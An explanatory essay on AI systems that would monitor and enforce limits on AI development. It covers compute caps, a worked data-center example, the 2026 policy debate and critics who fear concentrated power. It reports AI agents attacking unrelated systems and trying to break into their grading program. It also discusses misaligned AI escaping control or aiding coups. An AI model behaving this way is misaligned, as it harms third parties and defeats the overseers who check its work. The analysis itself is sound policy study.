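# Concentration of power through AI systems that monitor and enforce limits on AI development

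## How AI systems would monitor and enforce limits on AI development

Capability restraint is the deliberate slowing, limiting or stopping of work on more capable AI. It would rely on development limits, which are rules on what anyone may train or research, such as a cap on the computation used in one training run or a compulsory wait before a company uses its newest model to build the next one. Someone has to check that developers follow these rules and act when they don't, and many plans give much of both jobs to AI systems. The worry is that a system good at finding and stopping forbidden AI projects would also be good at finding and stopping other things, which could give the people who run it power over everybody else.

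### Why some people want limits

The main reason for limiting AI development is misalignment risk, the risk that capable AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control. Engineers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and a model can come to score well for reasons its makers never wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, cites a 2026 incident involving the developer OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Writing in September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm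 behaving the same way might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, though he gave no calculation for this.

The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei says this accelerated sharply around the summer of 2026. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers that far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international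 agreement. A brief slowdown among a few American companies would need much less monitoring and enforcement than a decade-long agreement between rival states.

Other people want limits for more ordinary reasons, such as jobs, cyberattacks and inequality. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the pseudonymous blogger josefely (2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) treats a slower pace as useful even to people who dislike safety regulation. He compares it to flattening the curve of an epidemic, because network defenders would have time to fix the vulnerabilities one model exposes before the next arrives, and legislators would have time to pass a bill within a single model generation.

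A developer that slows down alone, however, mostly hands its lead to a competitor. Even if both sides would prefer a slower race, each does better by racing whenever it suspects that the other is racing too. Verification, which means checking that a party keeps to an agreement without having to take its word, could change this, but the speed of AI makes checking harder. Leicht notes that some bills in Congress rely on regular reports from companies, and much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Leicht adds that if AI systems quickly build their next generations, even human safety experts inside the company may not understand what is happening. The case for using AI in oversight is that it can read everything, at all hours, at something like the speed of the work it oversees. Amodei makes a broader point in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he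 expects AI systems to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

### Compute, chips and algorithmic progress

Most proposals for limiting AI development focus on compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 of them. A run of that size occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, in a building that draws as much electricity as a town. Proposals target compute because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, but have no comparable way to track ideas.

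The supply of these chips depends on very few firms. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the largest share of them. A government with influence over any of these firms can slow the flow of chips to a developer or a whole country, as the United States already does to China through export controls. Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory, since their owners can move or resell them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports the Chip Security bill. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have required exported AI chips to include a way to check their location.

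Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same AI capability with less compute, works against all of this. Suppose a model takes 40,000 chips and ninety days to train. If researchers find methods twice as efficient, they can train it in the same time with 20,000 chips, and after another doubling with 10,000. A ceiling fixed in FLOP therefore allows more and more capable models, while a forbidden project shrinks towards something that fits in an ordinary warehouse. The enforcers can keep lowering the ceiling, which catches more and more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, or they can restrict the research that produces better methods, which requires monitoring what researchers write, run and tell each other. How intrusive a limit must become therefore depends largely on how fast the methods improve.

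Leicht divides ways of slowing AI by what they act on. Input limits reduce the resources used for development, above all compute. Safety gates hold a developer back until its system meets a standard. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed in a given time. Leicht wants to use all three in sequence, but complains that nobody yet knows how to implement any of them. They also require different evidence. An input limit requires chip counts and some way to tell research from commercial service, since a company ordered to do less research has a strong incentive to label research as service. A safety gate requires test results and somebody with the authority to approve the next step, which people in this debate call greenlighting. A speed limit requires an agreed measure of progress and information about how a company uses its own models internally.

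### From raw data to a shutdown

Upholding any of these limits takes five stages: collecting data, interpreting it, making a finding, deciding on a response, and enforcing the decision. For example, suppose a group of states has agreed that nobody may train a model using more than 10^26 operations without registration and approval. In one of these states, a disused aluminum smelter begins to draw 60 megawatts again, though nobody has reopened it or registered a data center at the address.

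*Collecting.* Today people gather evidence of this kind piecemeal. Customs officers check export papers, intelligence analysts look at satellite pictures of places they already suspect, and companies report on themselves. A monitoring AI, meaning an AI system that looks for breaches of a development limit, could continuously check images from every satellite pass, the grid operator's meter readings, shipping records, the location signals of exported chips, and even job advertisements. At the smelter, it might connect the electricity use to a warm roof in infrared images and a year of cooling equipment deliveries to a company that seems to have no customers.

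*Interpreting.* Sixty megawatts will run about 40,000 chips if each takes 1.5 kilowatts, its share of the cooling included. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and manages 40 percent of that in practice, the building performs

40,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second.

A 90-day run, or about 7.8 million seconds, would come to roughly 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a little over the limit. But the same chips might be answering customers' questions with a model trained legally elsewhere, or the smelter might house a cryptocurrency mine and no AI chips. Electricity use helps to some extent in telling these apart, because customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while training and mining both use power at a fairly steady rate around the clock. Training also needs heavy traffic between the machines, and mining does not, but that traffic isn't visible from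 a satellite. A human analyst could work through this for one building in a few days, while a monitoring AI could do it every night for every large building in the world. With access to a site's logs, the AI could identify the job directly.

*Making a finding.* A finding is a formal statement that a breach has occurred, and unlike an analyst's opinion, it has consequences. In nuclear arms control, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report what they have seen, and a board of 35 member states judges whether a country has broken its obligations. An AI system could assemble the evidence against the smelter's owner and estimate the probability of a violation at, say, 85 percent. People would have to decide beforehand whether that is enough proof, and somebody would have to answer for false positives, where the system reports a violation that did not happen. It is unclear how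 closely people would review an AI monitor's flags.

*Deciding.* Licensing officials, ministers and, in grave cases, heads of government now decide how to respond to a suspected violation. For the smelter, they could ask the owner for an explanation, demand an inspection, stop deliveries of spare parts or take harsher action, and they would have to guess how the host state would react. An AI system could set out these options and forecast the reactions. It could also decide itself, if the states had agreed in advance that any finding above a certain probability triggers a fixed response. Such a rule would save time, which matters because the run at the smelter ends after ninety days and a courier can carry the finished model out of the country on a few hard drives.

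*Enforcing.* Enforcement is the response to a breach, which can range from a warning or a fine to cutting off chips, a cyberattack or a military strike. All of these currently need people, including prosecutors, customs officers, government hackers and pilots. Suppose the smelter's owner pays the fine, refuses the inspection and carries on. If the chips have a remote lock, a program could activate it. If they don't, AI agents could break into the site's network and ruin the training run; the OpenAI-Hugging Face agents conducted cyberattacks without anyone ordering them to. The next step would be drones and missiles, which AI can also help to aim.

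### The same tools for other purposes

Very little in this chain is specific to AI development, but the risk that the system will be put to other uses varies by stage and depends heavily on which data it takes in.

Chip registers and data center meters reveal something about a company's business but almost nothing about anyone's private life. Researchers' messages, code and travel reveal much more. If a system can detect from a group's messages that its members are pursuing a forbidden training method, the operator would only have to change its instructions to detect that they are organizing a strike, preparing a newspaper investigation or planning to run for office. Even a system that monitors only data centers could collect a competitor's trade secrets or details of another state's military work if it had to read code to classify it.

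The danger of AI monitoring depends less on the tool than on who can verify its findings. Whoever controls the monitoring AI could invent a violation at a rival's site or hide a real one at an ally's, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence could not easily tell. An office that approves AI development also decides who can build the strongest systems, and it could favor its political allies while technically following the rules. Enforcement tools have the widest range of other uses. A lock that stops a banned training run can also stop the computers of a hospital, a broadcaster or an opposing army if they use the same chips, and a team of AI agents able to break into a hidden data center can also break into a parliament's computers.

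States already have spies, hackers and missiles, and much of what AI would add is labor. If people handled the smelter case today, dozens of them would have to cooperate, including the analyst who reads the images, the official who signs the order and the engineer who cuts the power. Any of them could refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. AI systems that did most of this work would remove most of those chances to resist. The result could be power concentration, where a small group gains control over others and courts, elections, rivals or refusals to obey can no longer check that control. Misalignment risk would also remain, because a monitoring AI with its own goals would have access to the same data and locks.

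This argument applies only to the extent that a plan hands these stages over to AI systems. A plan that uses AI to sort satellite images and leaves the rest to human inspectors, judges and ministers replaces few people, while one that automatically locks chips when a violation is found replaces nearly all of them. Much of the disagreement about the danger is over which kind of plan an effective limit would need.

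### The debate in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They expect that AI may soon automate AI research, and they say that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a limit itself or specify who would control the tools. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, came closest to raising the concern about concentration of power in a personal comment, saying that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

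Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, much as some banks have government supervisors working on the premises. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified.

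OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition leads to bad outcomes but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf remarked that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection holds whether or not Amodei is sincere, because a leading company that helps write the limits has an interest in where they are set.

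The White House chose a milder approach. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." International limits looked unlikely. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although Amodei said the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

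In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed that Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January, pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. States could go further in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. The speed limit, the most concrete of these restraints, is a wait before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself starts with 14, according to a newsletter on his "Pacing 2.0" (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic has also put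 off training its next model by at least six weeks.

Three of the five elements (the assessments, the audits and the evaluators) collect and interpret evidence. They reach only developers that the law can find, so they would not cover a hidden site abroad. Amodei also rejects a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Such a deal would also need somebody to decide whether a rival state had broken it and somebody to act on that decision.

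Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI in the near future, whether or not a good method is ready. Without one, Leicht thinks, they will shut down one or two laboratories, or summon the chief executives and tell them that AI self-improvement is now illegal. Such improvised measures would give officeholders wide discretion, so delaying the design of enforcement does not avoid the problem of concentrated power.

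Limiting AI development may reduce the chance of losing control of AI but increase the chance that a few people control everyone else. Whether it does, and whether a well-designed monitoring and enforcement system could improve that tradeoff, is unsettled. Designers seem able to choose what data the system uses, how authority is divided between its stages, and how severe enforcement is. A world without limits also carries a risk of concentrated power, because a company or state that reached self-improving AI well ahead of its rivals might gain unchecked power without having to monitor anyone's data center.

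## The view that the enforcement machinery is the greater danger

Some critics think that the machinery for enforcing a limit on AI would be more dangerous than most of the AI projects it would stop. They include researchers who study coups, essayists who want to spread powerful AI widely, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform society overnight, and an adviser to President Trump who thinks people are panicking. Several would accept some limits, but all distrust any plan that lets one office watch AI development everywhere and shut it down.

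### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

The central argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to hold the streets, civil servants to carry out decrees, and a large workforce to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, so a ruler must keep enough of them willing. But developers could build AI systems that obey one person, and once such systems had replaced most soldiers and officials, that person would no longer have to persuade anybody. Strikes would lose their force, and the ruler could eventually discard even the allies who had helped.

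Forethought's argument is about armies and ministries, but it also applies to the inspectors and technicians who would enforce a limit on AI, as in the smelter case. Suppose a government wants to close a data center because an opposition party and two newspapers run their systems there. If people do the enforcement, a chain of them must go along with a false report of an unlicensed training run, but if AI systems replace them, the government needs only the few people who instruct those systems.

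Officials might be able to abuse the enforcement system without a false report. States leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labor would let leaders use those powers selectively against opponents. Rules on AI development would probably produce many small breaches, such as late registrations and miscounted chips. Suppose 5,000 sites commit one in a year and human inspectors can pursue 100. Inspectors would normally pick the worst, so a trivial case against a critic of the government would look odd. An AI system could document all 5,000, and an official could then pursue only the twenty sites that belong to critics, with genuine evidence for each and no need to ask an inspector to lie.

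AI systems could also refuse orders, if developers trained them to. Forethought does not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default and recommends training them to follow the law and to serve no party. Such refusals might stop the invented training run, but they would help less with the twenty genuine cases, since each is lawful and the pattern is visible only across all of them. A hidden loyalty to someone outside the government would be even harder to guard against.

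Human refusal has never been a dependable check, though. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and in each the plotters found enough willing people. A chip inspectorate could disable an opponent's computers, but it would need an army to hold a capital city. Its hacking ability is more worrying. Forethought lists cyber offense among the capabilities that could enable a coup, because an attacker might disable some of a country's automated weapons and take over others. An agency whose AI agents can break into any hidden data center would have much of that ability. The risk depends on how much of the army runs on software by then.

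### Controls that outlast the emergency

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A government that abuses chip inspections for four years and then loses an election does not meet the third condition. To show that enforcement is the greater danger, critics therefore need a reason to expect its abuse to last.

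Anton Leicht would accept more misuse of AI if that let more of the world share in its benefits. In *Locked Down*, he observes that states have usually brought powerful technologies under their control, from tanks to supercomputers. Strong encryption was an exception, because it was too hard to contain when the American government tried to restrict it. AI depends on large data centers, specialized chips and heavy investment, all of which a government can reach. Once a government had control, it could use its best systems to keep it, by monitoring chips and watching for developers who are catching up while it pushed further ahead. Enforcing a limit on AI development would require similar tools.

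In Leicht's account, controls tighten with each new scare because officials overreach and critics force only a partial retreat. In 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to its Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 series of models. A recent executive order lets the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, define which models count as a national security matter, and it gives officials about four weeks with a model before release. Leicht expects few outright bans and more delays, such as an evaluation that drags on or a call returned on Monday instead of Friday. Once the relevant facts are classified, the intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to decide, and few outsiders can contradict them.

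In the harshest case so far, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. This supports Leicht's point about official discretion. But the government used export controls and needed neither a monitoring AI nor an international agreement, so it would still have this power if no enforcement system were built. An AI-run system would extend the power's reach from a handful of famous companies to anybody who owns enough chips.

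Leicht thinks some lockdown is inevitable, because the security risks are real and politicians will not tolerate them. Leicht therefore proposes modest measures. Civilian agencies should stay involved, and outside evaluators should become better than the NSA at testing models, which would undercut the argument that only intelligence agencies are competent to do it. Congress should also pass a basic law soon, because legislatures that act during an emergency tend to hand power to the executive, as Congress did with the Patriot Act.

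### Defenses before lockdown

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, rejects lockdown more firmly. It argues that states and companies invest in people partly because they need their labor, so if AI does the work, they have less reason to care what happens to anyone. This is the curse in the title, and concentrated control over AI would make it worse. To avert an AI catastrophe, the essays strongly favor having engineers build protections that make catastrophes hard to cause, rather than having a government lock down the laboratories, centralize the technology and keep it from spreading. They argue that lockdown is the most likely way to bring on the curse.

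The Intelligence Curse's main example is a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), even if individual countries objected. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was larger than that. PauseAI itself concedes that centralization could make a takeover more likely by creating a single point of failure. The Intelligence Curse also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of constant surveillance of everybody, and the "temporary" dictatorship of the proletariat that became Stalin's. These are the most extreme examples available, and they count heavily against a world licensing authority but only a little against a register of large data centers or a 60-day wait between models.

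The alternative is to combine several partial defenses, none of which has to work every time. Against engineered pandemics, companies that make DNA to order would screen customers and the sequences they request, cities would test wastewater for fast-growing pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill airborne germs. Against cyberattacks, AI would rewrite old and badly maintained software, and mathematical proofs that programs are correct would become common. AI laboratories would treat their own systems as untrustworthy until they had good evidence otherwise. The Intelligence Curse proposes that governments fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccine production, and then let AI spread widely so that nobody gains a commanding lead.

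This program includes some enforcement. It would require DNA companies to check their customers, and it would ban the laboratory creation of viruses that could start a pandemic. The essays also suggest AI auditors for arms-control treaties, if the parties could verify the auditor and confirm that the data it inspects stays private. So the objection is mainly to an authority with general power over who may develop AI, and less to checks themselves. Monitoring buyers of synthetic DNA also intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring everyone with a computer.

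Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar preference from different premises. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, likens AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but only as slow-moving organizations adopted them. If that is right, AI's likely harms are familiar ones such as inequality. They argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would in that case "make things much worse" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They prefer resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks that nobody prevented.

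In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) renew the argument now that AI is far more capable. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available, so they think keeping AI out of the wrong hands will not be enough. They call resilience the most neglected defense and say it "must become central." They grant that slowing progress can buy valuable time, but they criticize opponents of the industry who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

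### Who gains from a slower pace

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises the president on technology, makes a more commercial objection. He says Amodei's November plan, with its audits and resident evaluators, amounts to "regulatory capture," in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him describing these requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb." An audit program that costs $20 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would bankrupt a startup with $15 million. Sacks adds that the plan cannot work for the many small, customized models that businesses now use.

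A law could spare startups by covering only the largest developers. VandeHei and Allen mention the usual reply to Sacks, that small models are dangerous too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. But if small models need oversight, small companies will have to pay for it, which supports part of Sacks's argument. Algorithmic progress strengthens the case for covering small companies, because it brings dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller developers each year. The compulsory wait between models is harder to explain as self-dealing. It gives competitors 60 to 90 days to catch up if it applies only to the leaders, though if it applies to everyone it tends to keep the companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is first.

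Sacks had raised a separate complaint in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI sought relief from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's answer that the companies are the frontier and can agree not to build superintelligence. He said they should stop asking for an exemption "so you can form a cartel," and stop asking for an approval process that would displace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. Amodei's later plan answers part of this complaint by keeping companies liable for a lack of reasonable care. The cartel charge is harder to answer, because competition law exists to prevent rivals from meeting to decide how fast their products may improve, whatever their motives.

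People who want strict regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but equally opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their answer to regulatory capture is a stronger and more independent regulator, while Sacks would rather have no regulator.

### A tyrannical state, a cartel and a dominant country

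These critics all warn about concentrated power, but they have different rulers in mind, and a safeguard against one can help another.

The first fear is that a state will turn the system on its own citizens. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could depose them, and that loyal AI could make this coalition unnecessary. The natural safeguards are domestic, such as courts, legislatures and an enforcement agency outside the security services.

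A cartel of companies could influence who may compete with them by helping to write the standards and supplying the evaluators or the monitoring AI. This would require no soldiers and might not break any law. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which the US government puts all AI development under a nine-member council. One company gets three of the seats and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block that company's merger, the council's models predict economic collapse and the attempt fails. Throughout the scenario, AI development appears to be under public control. Strong public regulators and antitrust enforcement would help prevent such corporate control, but they give more power to the state, which is what the first group fears.

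A dominant country poses a different problem, because its own citizens might keep their courts and elections while everyone else lost any say. Nvidia took 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs. A country with enough influence over both companies could impose limits on AI in all other countries while exempting its own intelligence agencies. Shared international control would reduce this danger, but an effective world body would have no outside rival to restrain it. The Intelligence Curse grants in a footnote that restricting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states reduces the risk of concentrated power. That may well be true inside those states, but the restrictions also strengthen whichever country imposes them.

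Forethought argues that if the leading country in AI were far enough ahead, a coup there could end with the coup's leaders controlling the rest of the world.

### If misalignment risk is high

Most of this argument holds even if the risk of misalignment is very high. AI would still let rulers rely on fewer people, emergency powers would still tend to last, and compliance would still cost small companies more. Using AI to enforce the limit would look worse, because nobody could be sure the enforcing systems were under control. Forethought considers it possible that misaligned AI could help a small group take power in a coup and later remove that group.

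Whether enforcement is the greater danger depends partly on how likely we are to lose control of AI without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcement halves the chance of losing control but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 5 to 12 percent. If the chance of losing control starts at 4 percent, enforcement raises the combined risk from 9 to 14 percent, but if it starts at 20 percent, the combined risk falls from 25 to 22 percent. This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad and mutually exclusive, and leaves out any tyranny that an unrestrained race might produce. Not everyone who worries about concentrated power considers it the larger threat, and 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem.

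A high risk of misalignment would most weaken the plan to build defenses first. Air filters and better software help against terrorists and against an AI that is only somewhat stronger than its opponents. The Intelligence Curse concedes that if an AI could improve itself to a very high level of power, the priority would be to keep anyone from creating a rogue one. It considers such rapid self-improvement unlikely, and argues that without it, a rogue AI would fare worse if many others also had capable AI. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by frontier AI agents, and see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can grade and open-ended ones. Amodei, however, describes a sharp acceleration that year.

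The critics differ in what they offer if the defenses are late. Sacks relies on liability and voluntary restraint. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so companies there can owe damages even if they weren't careless. But courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Sacks mainly responds by doubting the danger, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." The Intelligence Curse has no comparable fallback, and predicts that a mass-casualty attack with AI, or by an AI, would lead governments to centralize control anyway.

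Kapoor accepts more restraint than the word "resilience" suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement with people who expect AI to advance much faster than Kapoor does, supports independent audits, a government able to track AI development, and measures to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems autonomously, which would presumably rule out an AI with its own authority to lock the world's chips.

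Forethought argues that governments should avoid centralizing AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks." It acknowledges that a single project could ease the AI race, invest more in safety and better protect its models from theft. If a government does centralize development, Forethought says legislators, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project, and no official should be able to direct it alone. It wants these arrangements in place before AI can meaningfully help anyone stage a coup.

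## The view that limits require little new power

Many supporters of strict limits think these critics exaggerate how much would change. Governments already license reactors, inspect chemical plants and ban drugs, so a ban on the most dangerous AI research would add one more item to a long list of government controls. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods.

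Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* by saying that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. They argue that restricting one research program might matter a great deal to the AI industry but would hardly change a state that already regulates so much else. Governments banned chemical weapons and signed nuclear arms treaties without becoming totalitarian, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why one more ban would be different. They don't want states to intervene lightly, but they think superintelligence meets any reasonable standard for intervention. Their ban would also apply to governments, which partly answers Leicht's fear that a state would restrict AI and keep the best systems for itself, although a state could still keep the systems it already had.

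Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on acting soon, while frontier training still needs so much hardware that enforcers could leave ordinary people alone. Both writers accept that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and methods keep improving, so their ban would have to stop those improvements too.

### Chips and Xanax

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). The rules come from Plan A, a proposed slowdown agreement between the United States and China. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove they run the code they claim to.

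Alexander compares this to how the United States regulates Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. The rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory annoyance from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile. He adds that almost nobody called it tyranny when, in January 2026, the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to vet their customers and their customers' customers, and to send chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests.

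The drug comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the same American law covers Xanax and cocaine, and Alexander mentions the no-knock raids and street searches that came with the cocaine ban. Enforcement becomes harsh when many people want something they can easily hide, so chip rules will probably stay mild only while forbidden AI work needs conspicuous equipment that few people own. Plan A would also eventually put software on the chips that lets either Washington or Beijing halt them at any time. Drug regulation has no equivalent, and Alexander does not list this separately among the ways the plan would reduce freedom.

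Alexander does count Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as concentrating power. The plan would make up for this by forcing companies to publish their research, so that many others could build comparable systems. He concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the publication rule.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a full draft of an international ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. In practice, this means capping training runs, restricting some research and monitoring all but small clusters of AI chips.

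The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly every other country, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a threat. Countries that stayed out could not have AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A technical body under the council would keep the chip registers and propose changes to the rules.

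Members would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared sites. The smelter with 40,000 undeclared chips would therefore break the treaty before it trained anything. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at declared sites and approve each sizable training run in writing. Both countries would also continue their own spying, and the technical body would share everything it learned with them. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a procedure borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would face more than twenty of these inspections a year. The treaty would also protect employees who report violations and offer them asylum.

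A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that didn't settle the matter, the council would decide whether a violation had occurred. It could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" by other members, which might include disabling the chips.

The draft gives most of this work to human inspectors, intelligence officers and diplomats. It therefore keeps many people in roles where they can refuse orders, an ability Forethought wants to preserve, though a member could still automate its own share of the work.

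Scher and colleagues address abuse most directly in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. They admit that an authoritarian government could misuse centralized chips, monitored training runs and records of what researchers are doing. But they point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, controls technology exports, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting misuse through multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency.

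These safeguards protect governments better than they protect people. An accused government helps choose the inspectors who visit it, and it can complain to the council if other members misuse protective actions. But each member would set up a domestic agency to keep track of researchers in nearby fields and punish forbidden work. In a country without independent courts, it is hard to see who would restrain that agency. More spying could still do harm in a state that already spies on its citizens.

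### How far the arms treaties carry over

Scher and colleagues say that past treaties show states can agree to such mechanisms, but do not guarantee that the mechanisms would work for AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing, and North Korea built them after signing and then leaving. Four failures in half a century may be a good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built outside an AI treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Their enforcers would therefore have reason to be much stricter than nuclear inspectors have been.

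The treaties also banned weapons that few civilians wanted, and companies stood to lose little business from a ban on nerve gas. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared only 97 production facilities. AI, by contrast, earns companies large revenues, and people across the economy study it, improve it and use it at work. A ban on further progress would therefore face far more lobbying and evasion, and officials would have to interfere with people who had no hostile purpose.

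Technologies with civilian uses are better comparisons. The Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make American companies comply. Those companies had substitutes to sell, but a customer who wants a more capable AI model has only a partial substitute. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and encourage specialized AI for purposes such as medicine.

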